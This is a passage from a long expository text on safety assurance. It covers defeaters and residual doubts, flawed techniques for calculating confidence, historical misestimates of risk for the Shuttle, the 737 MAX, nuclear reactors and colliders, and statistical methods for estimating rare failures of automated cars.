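A reviewer who has a doubt records it as a defeater attached to the relevant part of the argument. The claim it affects then counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim. Good evidence elsewhere can't compensate. The engineers then investigate. If they refute the defeater, the claim regains its support, and they keep a record of the exchange for later reviewers. If they confirm it, they must change the argument or the system, or accept the problem as a residual doubt.

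They may accept a residual doubt only if it poses little risk. Bloomfield and Rushby use four classes of residual risk.

| Class | Meaning | What engineers may do |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | One such doubt exceeds the acceptable level of risk | Eliminate it or reduce the risk |
| Minor | One is acceptable, but many together might not be | Keep track of the number |
| Manageable | A group of minor doubts is acceptable in number and combined severity | Leave them in the case |
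| Negligible | Even many doubts of this kind are acceptable together | Leave them in the case |

If a static analysis tool can't tell whether a piece of code is safe, people have to review it and may make mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby call this risk minor and say that ten such cases might be acceptable, but not a hundred. They treat the tool's warnings about programming style as usually negligible, depending on local policy.

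Engineers usually express their judgment of whether the remaining doubts are acceptable in words, but that judgment depends on rough probabilities. If each reviewed warning has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of hiding a dangerous fault, the chance of at least one such fault is about 1% for ten warnings and about 9.5% for a hundred. An engineer who accepts ten warnings but not a hundred must have some idea of these figures.

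Bloomfield and Rushby calculate confidence only after these checks. They use the result mainly to compare arguments and decide where more work is worthwhile, for example when a less critical system doesn't justify the cost of the strongest evidence.

### Twelve ways to calculate confidence

One reason to calculate confidence last comes from a study by two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway's *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). They examined twelve techniques from fifteen papers. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, and one used weighted averages.

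For each technique, they first tried to reproduce the example its inventors had published. They then changed the example to look for a result that no sensible person would accept. Where they could, they kept the original weights and rules, so that nobody could blame an implausible result on misuse.

They found such results for nine of the twelve. Two of the others had no example they could reproduce, and the example for the last was unsuitable for this kind of test. Not finding a counterexample for these three is therefore not evidence that they work.

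In six of the techniques, good evidence could hide bad or missing evidence. In one example with 21 hazards, the analyst rates the evidence about one hazard as 5% sufficient and 90% insufficient. The calculated sufficiency of the whole argument falls only from 0.80 to 0.77, and the technique still accepts it. When Graydon and Holloway treat 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knows about it, sufficiency drops to 0.08 and the technique rejects the argument.

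Some problems were specific to one technique. For example, one technique assessed a list of hazards with a questionnaire, which asked whether someone independent had checked the list, whether there were attendance records for the workshops and whether there was information about the staff's competence. Two engineers known to be incompetent could check each other's work and get a very high score, because records showing their incompetence would still count as information about competence.

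Graydon and Holloway also looked for evidence that the techniques work, and found only two attempts to collect it. In one, 31 master's students judged short arguments on a five-point scale. Their answers typically differed from the technique's by 0.66 to 1.10 points, about as much as a student's answers differed when they judged the same argument twice. This is encouraging, but the inventors had used the same answers to set the technique's parameters. In the other, 13 of 21 safety experts who had seen a presentation agreed that a technique would make assessments more accurate, but the study did not measure accuracy.

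The counterexamples show that these techniques can fail badly, but not how often they fail in practice. A flawed technique could still be better than unaided judgment, and Graydon and Holloway say that finding out would take experiments or historical studies. They put the burden of proof on the techniques' inventors and warn that people may trust a number more than they should.

Looking for defeaters also needs testing, because the study does not show that it leads teams to better decisions than calculating confidence does. Goodenough and colleagues say their approach still needs trials to see how easily engineers can find and eliminate defeaters, and whether it works for large systems.

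### One subclaim split into ten

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that their own calculations avoid all of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. One counterexample concerns averages. If confidence in two subclaims is 95% and 50%, the average is 72.5%. Dividing the first subclaim into ten smaller ones, each with 95% confidence, raises the average to (10 × 95 + 50) / 11, or 90.9%, though nobody has learned anything new about the system.

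They call this example contrived. They think the argument should divide naturally into parts, so the number of parts is not arbitrary. They add that confidence in the smaller parts would be lower. If engineers divide one test campaign into ten, for example, each tenth provides less confidence than the whole.

For the average to remain at 72.5%, confidence in each of the ten parts would have to fall to about 75%. That might happen when engineers divide up evidence, as in the test campaign. When they divide up a claim, confidence in each part should rise. Suppose the original subclaim is that the system controls ten hazards. If this is true, each of the ten smaller claims must be true, so confidence in each must be at least 95%. If the smaller claims are independent and equally likely, confidence in each is about 99.5%, and the average rises further, to 95%.

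A better reply is that the problem comes from giving all the subclaims equal weight. If the original subclaim covers half the risk, its ten parts should share that half, with 5% of the total weight each. If each part has 95% confidence, the average then stays at 72.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby's weighted average allows for this, but someone has to justify the weights. In every example with hazard weights that Graydon and Holloway found, the inventors had made the weights equal.

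If the system is safe only when both subclaims are true, weights don't help, because confidence in its safety can't be more than 50%, however the engineers divide the argument.

### A hazard list that nobody trusts

Another counterexample concerns a technique that applies a standard Bayesian network to each step of an argument. In the published example, the system is considered safe because two hazards have been eliminated. With 85% confidence that the list of hazards is complete, the technique gives 89.5% confidence in safety. When Graydon and Holloway reduced confidence in the list's completeness to 0.1%, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%. Someone who is almost certain that the list is incomplete should be much less confident that the system is safe.

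The published results fit a straight line, which means that the network assigns 90% confidence to safety if the list of hazards is complete and 86.4% if it isn't. The problem is that the network treats a missing hazard as nearly harmless. An engineer could correct this by changing the 86.4%, but somebody would first have to notice it in the network's tables.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that reviewers using Assurance 2.0 would reject the argument before calculating anything, because they couldn't accept such a doubtful claim about the list as true. They also say their own rule, which multiplies confidence in the subclaims (90% here) by confidence in the list, gives sensible answers.

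The table compares their rule with the network and with a full calculation that includes the chance that the system is safe even if the list is incomplete. The last column assumes, for illustration, that this chance is 50%.

| Confidence that the list is complete | Safety, by the published network | Safety, by multiplication | Safety, by the full calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% | 89.9% | 90.0% |
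| 85% | 89.5% | 76.5% | 84.0% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% | 0.09% | 50.0% |

Multiplication at least gives a lower figure when confidence is lost, but its last figure is as implausible as the network's. The product is only a lower limit, as with the earlier sideclaims, because the design may happen to handle a hazard that the list leaves out.

### Doubts too moderate to stop an argument

Reviewing the argument first deals with the extreme cases, because reviewers would not accept a claim they thought had a 0.1% chance of being true, and probably not one with a 50% chance. The difficulty is with claims that reviewers accept but are less sure of.

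Bloomfield and Rushby respond to the hazard-list example by rejecting the argument when confidence in the list is almost zero, but they calculate a result when confidence is 85%. If the argument counts as sound at 85%, reviewers can approve it while believing there is a 15% chance that the list omits a hazard. That is hard to reconcile with indefeasibility, because someone with that much doubt can easily imagine discovering a missing hazard, which would change the verdict. Either 85% confidence should fail the review, or the standard is looser in practice than its definition suggests.

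Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a logical review can't distinguish between claims that reviewers accept with different degrees of certainty. They expect calculating confidence to identify the weaker ones. But they say that one weak subclaim among many has little effect on the result of most methods, including their new one.

Suppose a claim has twenty equally weighted subclaims, and reviewers accept them all. Confidence is 99% in nineteen and 80% in the last. The average is about 98%, only one point lower than if all twenty were at 99%. If the claim needs every subclaim, confidence in it can't exceed 80%, and if the subclaims are independent, it is about 66%. Neither the review nor the average would draw attention to the weak subclaim here.

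Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using their older calculations, which multiply confidences or add up doubts, as a supplementary check because they are very sensitive to weak subclaims. Assessors could also report the lowest confidence next to the average. Either method would prompt them to look for the specific reason behind the remaining 20% doubt, and the search for defeaters could resume from there.

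### What practitioners think and how long it takes

Many engineers use simpler methods. Goodenough and colleagues quote an earlier source that describes current practice as often "very pragmatic", such as marking the evidence in a diagram with traffic-light colors. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) examines which methods people use and what stops them from using others. Bloomfield and Rushby report that few participants in this and similar studies were enthusiastic about numbers. Some doubted that a nuanced assessment could be "reduced to a number", and some doubted that the results would be trustworthy. Bloomfield and Rushby hope that simpler calculations, used alongside reviews, will answer these concerns.

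Another barrier was the extra work of calculating confidence. Diemert and Weber estimate this work in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026), using six published arguments to choose a typical size. For an argument with about 350 elements, they estimate 14 hours for a method based on Bayesian networks, 26 hours for one based on Dempster–Shafer theory, and 13 hours for their own method, Certus, which describes belief in words such as "low" and "certain". These estimates assume that engineers can use default settings for four fifths of the steps.

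The estimated hours depend mostly on a guess about how long each judgment takes. Diemert and Weber assume five minutes for each judgment about a piece of evidence and half a minute for each decision about how claims combine, and say they chose both figures by intuition. With 132 pieces of evidence, the judgments take 11 of the 14 hours estimated for the Bayesian network method. If each judgment took an hour instead, which seems possible for something like a hazard analysis, the total would be about 135 hours.

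Engineers who remove doubts without calculating confidence would save only part of this time, because they still have to judge the evidence. They also have to find and answer the defeaters. The six arguments contain 99 defeaters on average, and the one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN contains 105. Diemert and Weber did not estimate how long this work takes. If each defeater took two hours, an average argument would take about 200 hours, far more than the calculation.

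## How often accepted safety claims prove wrong, and by how much

If assessors are 95% confident in each of a hundred safety claims, about five should turn out false. Bishop and colleagues want companies and regulators to study how often accepted claims have been wrong, and how badly, because any estimate of the risk from a new system depends on both. Nobody has kept such a record across industries, but in a few well-known cases the original claim can be compared with what happened later.

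### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

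NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 missions, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. If the risk of loss was 1 in 100,000 per flight, as managers estimated, the chance of exactly two losses was about one in a million. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, it was about 24%. Someone who started out 99.9% sure of the managers' estimate, and gave the engineers' estimate the other 0.1%, should have ended up less than 1% sure of the managers' estimate.

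The managers' figure had little basis in failure records. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* describes a study that found a failure rate of about 1 in 40 for such boosters. NASA set this aside and "decided to assume" 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000. Challenger is therefore a poor test of careful risk analysis, because the managers didn't use it to reach their figure.

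Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used NASA's latest risk model and 30 years of flights to calculate the shuttle's risk at earlier dates. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, report her result for the first flight, a 1 in 12 chance of losing the crew. To estimate what a detailed analysis at the time would have shown, they removed what NASA had learned from the two accidents. Just before Challenger's last flight, the risk was about five times what such an analysis would have shown.

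By this account even the engineers were too optimistic, though 1 in 12 may be somewhat high. Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, and at a constant 1 in 12, the first 24 would have had only about a 12% chance of all returning safely. Analysts who already know which parts failed may overestimate how likely those failures were.

The Shuttle's risk also changed over time, so no single claim could have covered it. The redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%. Years later, NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank, more debris hit the Shuttle, and the risk rose by about 80%.

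The Space Shuttle's main engines are a useful comparison because they never destroyed a Shuttle. Feynman collected four estimates of the chance that the engines would cause a mission to fail.

| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure per mission | Chance of 135 missions without one |
|---|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% |
| Engineers at the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 | 98.7% |
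| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 | 64% |
| Independent consultant | 1 or 2 in 100 | 26% or 7% |

The clean record is only weak evidence for the lower estimates, and it can't show whether the managers were right about the engines.

NASA had also overestimated risk. According to Jones, an analysis for the Apollo program put the chance of success below 5%, and the agency's head stopped such analyses because he feared the numbers would do harm. Apollo then landed six crews on the Moon and lost no one in space.

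### How large a margin to add

Benjamin and colleagues use comparisons of total and known risk to suggest how much to add to a calculated risk for hazards that analysts have missed or underrated. On early flights of the Soviet Soyuz family of rockets, the total risk was about ten times the known risk. For the American Atlas it was about three times, and for Delta, which improved on an existing rocket, the two were about equal. In each case the total risk halved after about 40 flights, as engineers fixed what had gone wrong.

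They suggest adding about four times the calculated risk for a new system built with new technology under heavy time and cost pressure, and nothing for one that has flown 125 times and whose failure rate has levelled off.

These multiples come mostly from rockets that failed at least once in a hundred flights, and they may be far too small for claims of lower failure rates. An overlooked hazard that causes 1 failure in 10,000 flights adds only 1% to a claimed failure rate of 1 in 100, but it makes the true rate about 100,000 times as high as a claimed rate of 1 in a billion.

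### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the airflow. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after false readings from a single sensor on each aircraft repeatedly triggered MCAS. The crashes killed 346 people.

In its safety assessment, Boeing classed a mistaken activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" failure, two levels below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had checked this assumption in a simulator without simulating a faulty sensor. The test pilots therefore didn't get the additional warnings and conflicting instrument readings that the crews in the accidents faced.

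The classification mattered because the FAA's guidance allows a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a catastrophic one only once in a billion. Boeing could meet the looser limit with one sensor. It may have estimated the sensor's failure rate correctly, but it was wrong about what would happen after a failure, and no amount of data on sensors would have revealed that mistake.

The fleet had made roughly half a million flights and had two fatal crashes when regulators grounded it, a rate of about four per million flights. Two crashes are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and anything from about 0.5 to 14 per million would be consistent with them. The count also ended just after a crash, which tends to inflate the estimate. But even 0.5 per million, with flights of two or three hours, is more than a hundred times the limit for a single catastrophic failure.

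After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

### Nuclear reactors

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400) estimated that an American power reactor would have a core melt once in 20,000 years of operation. Some experts distrusted the figure from the start. Downer (2013), in *Disowning Fukushima*, recounts that in 1978 a review group sponsored by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found that such studies did not emphasise their uncertainties enough.

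Every worldwide count includes the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, point out that three reactors melted down at Fukushima, so the total could be three or five. The table compares the 1975 estimate with several ways of counting, using round figures for years of operation.

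| What counts | Accidents | Reactor-years | Observed rate compared with the estimate | Chance of at least this many if the estimate were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American reactors only | 1 | 4,000 | 5 times | 18% |
| Worldwide, Fukushima as one | 3 | 15,000 | 4 times | 4% |
| Worldwide, Fukushima as three | 5 | 15,000 | 7 times | 0.1% |
| A broader list of core damage | 8 | 15,000 | 11 times | 0.0001% |

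The last two percentages are too low, because they were calculated as if the accidents were independent, but one tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. Still, every way of counting gives a rate about four to eleven times the estimate. That is a serious error, but much smaller than the one in the Shuttle managers' figure.

Benjamin and colleagues partly defend the study. Poor control-room instruments turned the accident at Three Mile Island into a meltdown, and operators at Chernobyl made the kind of errors that no analysis covered at the time. Only Fukushima came from a risk that analysts knew about, and one accident in 15,000 reactor-years is close to what the study predicted. This is a fair defence of the study's arithmetic, but people who live near a reactor need to know the risk from all causes.

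Benjamin and colleagues also suggest that the early rate was ten times the estimate, since two accidents happened in the first 4,000 reactor-years. That seems too high, because a count that stops around the time of an accident exaggerates the rate. Leaving out the last accident to correct for this gives a factor of five.

After Fukushima, critics complained that official estimates of reactor accident rates were far below the rate that world statistics implied. Apostolakis, then an NRC commissioner, was concerned that this complaint rested on an oversimplified analysis, and he started the project for which Siu, Stutzke and colleagues wrote *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (2016). His concern was reasonable, because reactors differ a great deal. NUREG-1150, a 1990 NRC study of five American plants, gave average estimates for accidents that start inside the plant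 ranging from about 4 in a million per year to about 3 in 10,000 per year. A single world average could therefore be far from the true rate for any particular plant.

But there is also reason to expect the calculations to be too low. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (Wortman, Kee and Kannan, 2021) argues that such calculations can't represent the dependence between the event that starts an accident and the equipment meant to stop it. Suppose a large tsunami hits a plant once in 1,000 years, and its backup generators fail one time in 1,000. Multiplying the two gives one accident in a million years. If the wave also floods the generators, as one did at Fukushima, the rate is one accident in 1,000 years.

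The gap is wider for the worst accidents. Sornette and colleagues calculate that the standard estimates imply about 0.1 large releases of radioactivity in the history of nuclear power, whereas there have been two to four. They also compared an older risk curve with a database of 99 incidents and found that the curve understated the frequency of accidents costing over a billion dollars by a factor of about a hundred. They caution that conclusions from so few large accidents are unreliable. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) analysed a later database of 174 accidents, in which Fukushima alone accounts for almost 60% of the damage.

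### Explaining accidents away

Downer asks why nuclear risk estimates kept their credibility after Fukushima, and finds four common defences. The first is that the estimate was not wrong, because the disaster was beyond what the plant was meant to withstand. The second is that the accident has no bearing on other reactors, because they have different designs or regulators. The third is that the calculations were sound but somebody broke the rules. The fourth is that the assessments were flawed but experts have since corrected them.

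Any of these reasons for discounting an accident may be true in a given case. Chernobyl's design was very different from American ones, and engineers do learn from accidents. But a supporter of the method can always find a reason that fits, so no accident ever counts against it. Supporters could avoid this by stating in advance which accidents would count.

Such arguments are hard to settle for new designs. Downer's *Fukushima and the institutional invisibility of nuclear disaster* (The Ecologist, 2014) contrasts the historical record, about one serious meltdown in 3,000 reactor-years, with a manufacturer's estimate of one in 1.6 million for its new reactor. The record can't refute the estimate because it comes from older reactors, but the manufacturer still has to justify an improvement of about 500 times.

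### Particle colliders and flawed arguments

In the late 1990s, some people worried that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. One analysis put the chance below two in a billion per year of operation. A single accident would have left nobody to record it, so we cannot estimate the risk by counting past accidents. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) asked how often arguments of this kind are wrong.

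Ord and colleagues use the same formula as Bloomfield and Rushby to account for the chance that an argument is wrong. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the chance that its argument has a serious flaw is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of catastrophe given such a flaw is also 1 in 1,000, the total chance of catastrophe is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

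They looked for evidence on error rates in several places.

| What researchers checked | Share with errors |
|---|---|
| Biomedical papers, by retractions | 0.006%, or an estimated 0.1% to 1% if all journals got the scrutiny of the best |
| Drug doses in hospitals | 1% to 2% |
| Statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | 11% |
| Spreadsheets in use | 88% |

The figures vary because they measure different things. Most of the errors in the two journals were slips in rounding or copying, which may not change a paper's conclusion, but many serious flaws do not lead to a retraction. None of these figures is the error rate of safety reports, which are checked more than spreadsheets but can be long. The Brookhaven argument had around 30 steps, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give about a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

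The physicists' safety argument for the collider had a flaw. It relied on the fact that natural collisions in space, some of them more energetic than the collider's, had not destroyed the stars and planets we can see. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers will always find that their own planet has survived, however rare survival is. They corrected for this and still concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year.

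This fits the most common reply to Ord and colleagues. A reader commenting on *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009) says that a flaw in the safety argument would mean only that nobody had proved the collider safe, not that disaster was certain. Another reader, commenting on the blog post *Advancing Certainty*, argues that when a calculation proves wrong, we should go back to what we believed before it. For example, someone who miscalculates the odds of a lottery is still very unlikely to win.

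Ord and colleagues argue that with so much at stake, even a small chance that a flaw leads to disaster is too high. Their own example puts that chance at 1 in 1,000. They imagine that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN. With 6.5 billion people at risk and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to stay within that limit. They thought it too bold to assume this without a further argument.

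Michelangelo Mangano, a CERN physicist who had co-written a safety analysis of the LHC, objected strongly. "I can apply that estimate of a 1-in-1,000 chance to everything," he said, according to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*. Ord answered that the reasoning was meant only for experiments that could end humanity. He and his colleagues add in their paper that dropping a pencil could not plausibly destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as dangerous.

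The objection is stronger for colliders than for engineered systems. A collider could produce strange matter that swallows the Earth only if several unproven hypotheses were all true, so the chance of disaster would be small even without a safety report. But rockets explode fairly often. When the argument for the Shuttle's boosters failed, the next best guide was the record of similar rockets, which had failed about 1 time in 50.

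Mangano's own analysis with Steven Giddings deals well with possible flaws, because its conclusion fails only if three arguments all fail. The first is that any black holes the LHC made would evaporate. The second is that if they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, and then natural collisions would already have shown them to be harmless. The third is that even if both of these are wrong, the long lives of certain dense stars rule out black holes that could consume the Earth quickly.

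Further calculation within a single theory does little to justify more confidence in a safety claim, because the theory itself may be wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that Mangano has spoken of probabilities below 10^-40. Nobody can be sure enough of a physical theory to justify a probability that low.

Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument could be flawed. Even if there is a 90% chance that it is, in which case we should trust the report's estimate of one in a billion, the 10% chance that it is sound raises the overall estimate to about one in ten million.

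### Experts whose answers researchers can check

Another way to test stated confidence is to ask people questions whose answers can be checked. In a 1969 experiment, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true values of various quantities. About 43% of the true values fell outside those ranges. Specialists can also do badly. In the 1970s, seven prominent geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay under it gave way. Each gave a range they considered 50% likely to contain the actual height, and none of the seven ranges contained it.

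The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that takes such results into account. Before experts estimate the quantity of interest, they answer about ten questions from their field. For each question, they give a middle value and a range that should contain the answer 90% of the time. If an expert's ranges miss five answers out of ten, the method gives that expert very little weight, because someone with accurate confidence would do that badly only about once in 600 tries. Among experts who pass, those with narrower ranges get more weight.

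Cooke and colleagues have collected results from dozens of these studies. By 2021 their recent data covered about 530 experts and 580 questions. Most experts did poorly individually, but weighting their judgments by performance gave more accurate predictions than weighting them equally. The differences between experts were also too consistent to be due to luck. This is good evidence that some people's stated confidence deserves more trust than others', and that a short test can help identify those people.

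Performance on calibration questions is weaker evidence about claims of extreme safety. Ten questions can reveal that someone's 90% ranges are right only half the time, but they can't show whether claims made with 99.9% confidence are right 99.9% of the time. By the rule of three, that would take about 3,000 such claims without an error. Answering calibration questions and judging extreme safety may also require different skills. An engineer might estimate the failure rate of valves very accurately and still overlook a tsunami that floods the generators. If everyone on a panel overlooks the same hazard, weighting their judgments differently won't help.

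### Cases chosen because something went wrong

People study the Shuttle, Fukushima and the 737 MAX because they failed, and this makes accepted safety claims look less reliable than they are. If 1,000 systems are each correctly judged to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster during their lifetimes, about one will still have a disaster. Someone who studies only that system might conclude that its assessors were badly wrong.

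Bishop and colleagues think that carefully demonstrated claims usually aren't very dangerously wrong. Many aircraft types have never had a crash like the MAX's, which is consistent with this view. But the lack of accidents doesn't rule out large errors, because a fleet could fail a hundred times as often as claimed and still have no accident for years.

A fairer study would list claims when regulators accept them and follow them all. It would also count events short of an accident, which are much more common. The FAA, for example, issues orders called airworthiness directives when it finds an unsafe condition in an approved aircraft. Many of these concern wear or manufacturing defects, so researchers would have to pick out the ones that contradict the original assessment. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) uses precursors, events that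 could have developed into something worse, to estimate how often core damage occurs.

Such events help only if people recognise them as warnings. On several flights before Challenger's last, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the boosters, but NASA counted those flights as successes. In one case the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in a test, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all.

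## Whether rare failures can be estimated from indirect evidence

Engineers can estimate the probability of a failure they have never seen in several ways. They can extrapolate from near misses, as NASA could have done with the eroded seals on the Shuttle's boosters. They can also simulate dangerous conditions more often than they really occur or, for a neural network, calculate the probability from its internal values. These methods give estimates far lower than direct testing could support, but each relies on an assumption that testing can't check. Part of the subjective judgement is therefore about the model used to make the estimate, rather than the safety claim itself. This can still be progress if the model is easier to examine than the claim.

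### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are much more common than accidents. Suppose a company scores the severity of each near miss of its automated cars on a scale from 0, for the mildest event it records, to 14, for a fatal crash. It has 100 near misses, nearly all scoring below 5, and wants to know how often one would reach 14.

According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, values above a high threshold follow one of three patterns for a wide range of distributions. They may stop at some maximum, become rarer by a constant factor with each step (an exponential tail), or become rarer more slowly than that (a heavy tail). The company fits one of these patterns to its near misses and uses the fit to estimate the probability at 14.

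The table gives an example of each, with the chance of exceeding severity x equal to (1 − x/11)^10, e^(−x) and (1 + x/9)^(−10).

| | Tail with a maximum | Exponential tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses above 1, out of 100 | 39 | 37 | 35 |
| Above 2 | 13 | 14 | 13 |
| Above 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Above 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Chance that a near miss reaches 14 | 0 | 1 in 1.2 million | 1 in 12,000 |

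Nobody could tell the exponential tail from the heavy tail with 100 near misses. If the cars have one near miss every 10,000 miles, the exponential tail implies a fatal crash every 12 billion miles and the heavy tail implies one every 120 million. Human drivers in the United States had about one per 92 million miles in 2013. The same data would therefore fit a car slightly safer than a human driver and one over a hundred times safer.

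With 10,000 near misses, the expected numbers above 4 would be about 109, 183 and 253, which the company could easily distinguish. But it would still have to assume that the curve keeps its shape from 4 to 14, and that fatal crashes develop in the same way as near misses. This is plausible for a car that brakes late, which will have near misses of every severity. But a car that doesn't recognise a person lying in the road may hit someone without having had any near misses first.

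Disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from an automated car, are similar indirect evidence. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of disengagements reported by Waymo. They compared each model's earlier forecasts with what happened next and used the errors to correct its later forecasts. The corrected forecasts can help a company plan its tests.

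Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that disengagements are poor evidence of a self-driving car's safety. Disengagements may become rarer because the car has improved, or because the drivers have come to trust it and no longer intervene when they should. A company that regulators judge by its disengagements also has a reason to reduce them even if that doesn't make the car safer.

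### Simulating danger more often

A simulator lets engineers create as many dangerous situations as they like. Suppose a simulated car crashes only when heavy rain, a pedestrian stepping out suddenly and a sensor fault all occur on the same trip. Each happens on 1 trip in 100, independently of the others, so the probability of a crash is 10^-6. Ordinary simulation would take about a million trips to produce one crash.

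If a crash happens only when three independent conditions coincide, and each is present on 1% of real trips, engineers could use importance sampling to estimate the crash rate. They would simulate trips with each condition present half the time. All three would then coincide on 1 trip in 8, so 1,000 trips would produce about 125 crashes. To correct for the added danger, the engineers would weight each crash by the ratio of its real probability to its simulated one, which is (0.01 / 0.5)^3, or 8 × 10^-6. The estimated crash rate would be 125 × 8 × 10^-6 / 1,000, or 10^-6 per trip, with a standard error of about 8%. Ordinary simulation would need about 140 million trips to be as precise.

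Splitting estimates the same figure in stages. Engineers run 1,000 trips and keep the 100 in which the car came closest to crashing. They make ten copies of each, let the copies continue with new random variations, and again keep the closest tenth. If a tenth of the trips pass each of six stages, the estimated probability of a crash is 0.1^6, or 10^-6. This takes 6,000 trips and has a standard error of about 23% at best. Engineers don't have to know in advance which conditions are dangerous, but they need a measure of how close a trip came to a crash. If some crashes happen without the car first getting "close" by that measure, splitting is likely to miss them.

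The standard errors leave out any failure that the engineers didn't think to look for. Suppose the car also has a fault that makes it crash on 1 trip in 100,000, whatever the weather. The 1,000 trips with extra rain, pedestrians and sensor faults have only about a 1% chance of revealing it. The engineers would probably still report a crash rate of 10^-6, give or take 8%, when the real rate is 11 times that.

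The estimate also depends on the frequencies the engineers put in. If heavy rain causes the sensor fault half the time, the three conditions coincide on 1 trip in 20,000, and the real probability of a crash is fifty times the estimate.

Engineers can check a simulator against real driving for common events such as hard braking, but not for events that happen once in a million trips. Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues. They would count such miles only as far as the simulation can be trusted. If none of those miles had included a fatal crash, the rule of three would put the fatal crash rate below 3 × 10^-10 per simulated mile. But suppose an assessor sees a 1% chance that the simulator omits something that would make the real cars ten times as deadly as human drivers. That possibility alone adds about 10^-9 per mile to the assessor's estimate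 of the real rate, which is more than three times the limit from simulation.

A simulator divides the judgement about a safety claim into smaller questions, some of which engineers can answer with data. For example, they can look up how often it rains heavily and test whether rain causes sensor faults. Doubt remains about whatever the simulator omits, as it does about the "other" category in a list of scenarios, so the claim still rests partly on judgement.

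### Miles driven by automated cars

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. They used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. Other claims require very different distances under the same calculation.

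| Claim | Miles without such an event, for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| At most one crash per million miles | 3 million |
| At most one crash per 10 million miles | 30 million |
| No more deaths per mile than human drivers | 275 million |
| A hundredth as many deaths per mile as human drivers | 27.5 billion |

Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads by 2020, enough to test only the first of these claims. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would take five and a half years to test the third and 550 years to test the fourth.

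Ordinary car crashes are the easiest to measure because they are frequent. A fleet that crashed 20 times in 20 million miles would have an observed rate of one crash per million miles, and the data would be consistent with a true rate of anything from about 0.6 to 1.5. Companies can therefore test claims about ordinary crashes by sampling, and a large fleet can also test the claim that automated cars kill no more people than human drivers do. A fleet of that size cannot test the claim that they kill a hundredth as many.

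These figures assume that the car doesn't change, but companies update the software while they collect the miles. If they restart the count after each update, as after a repair, a fleet of 1,000 cars with monthly updates would drive about 4 million miles on each version. Even with no deaths, that would only support a claim that the death rate is below about 66 times the human rate.

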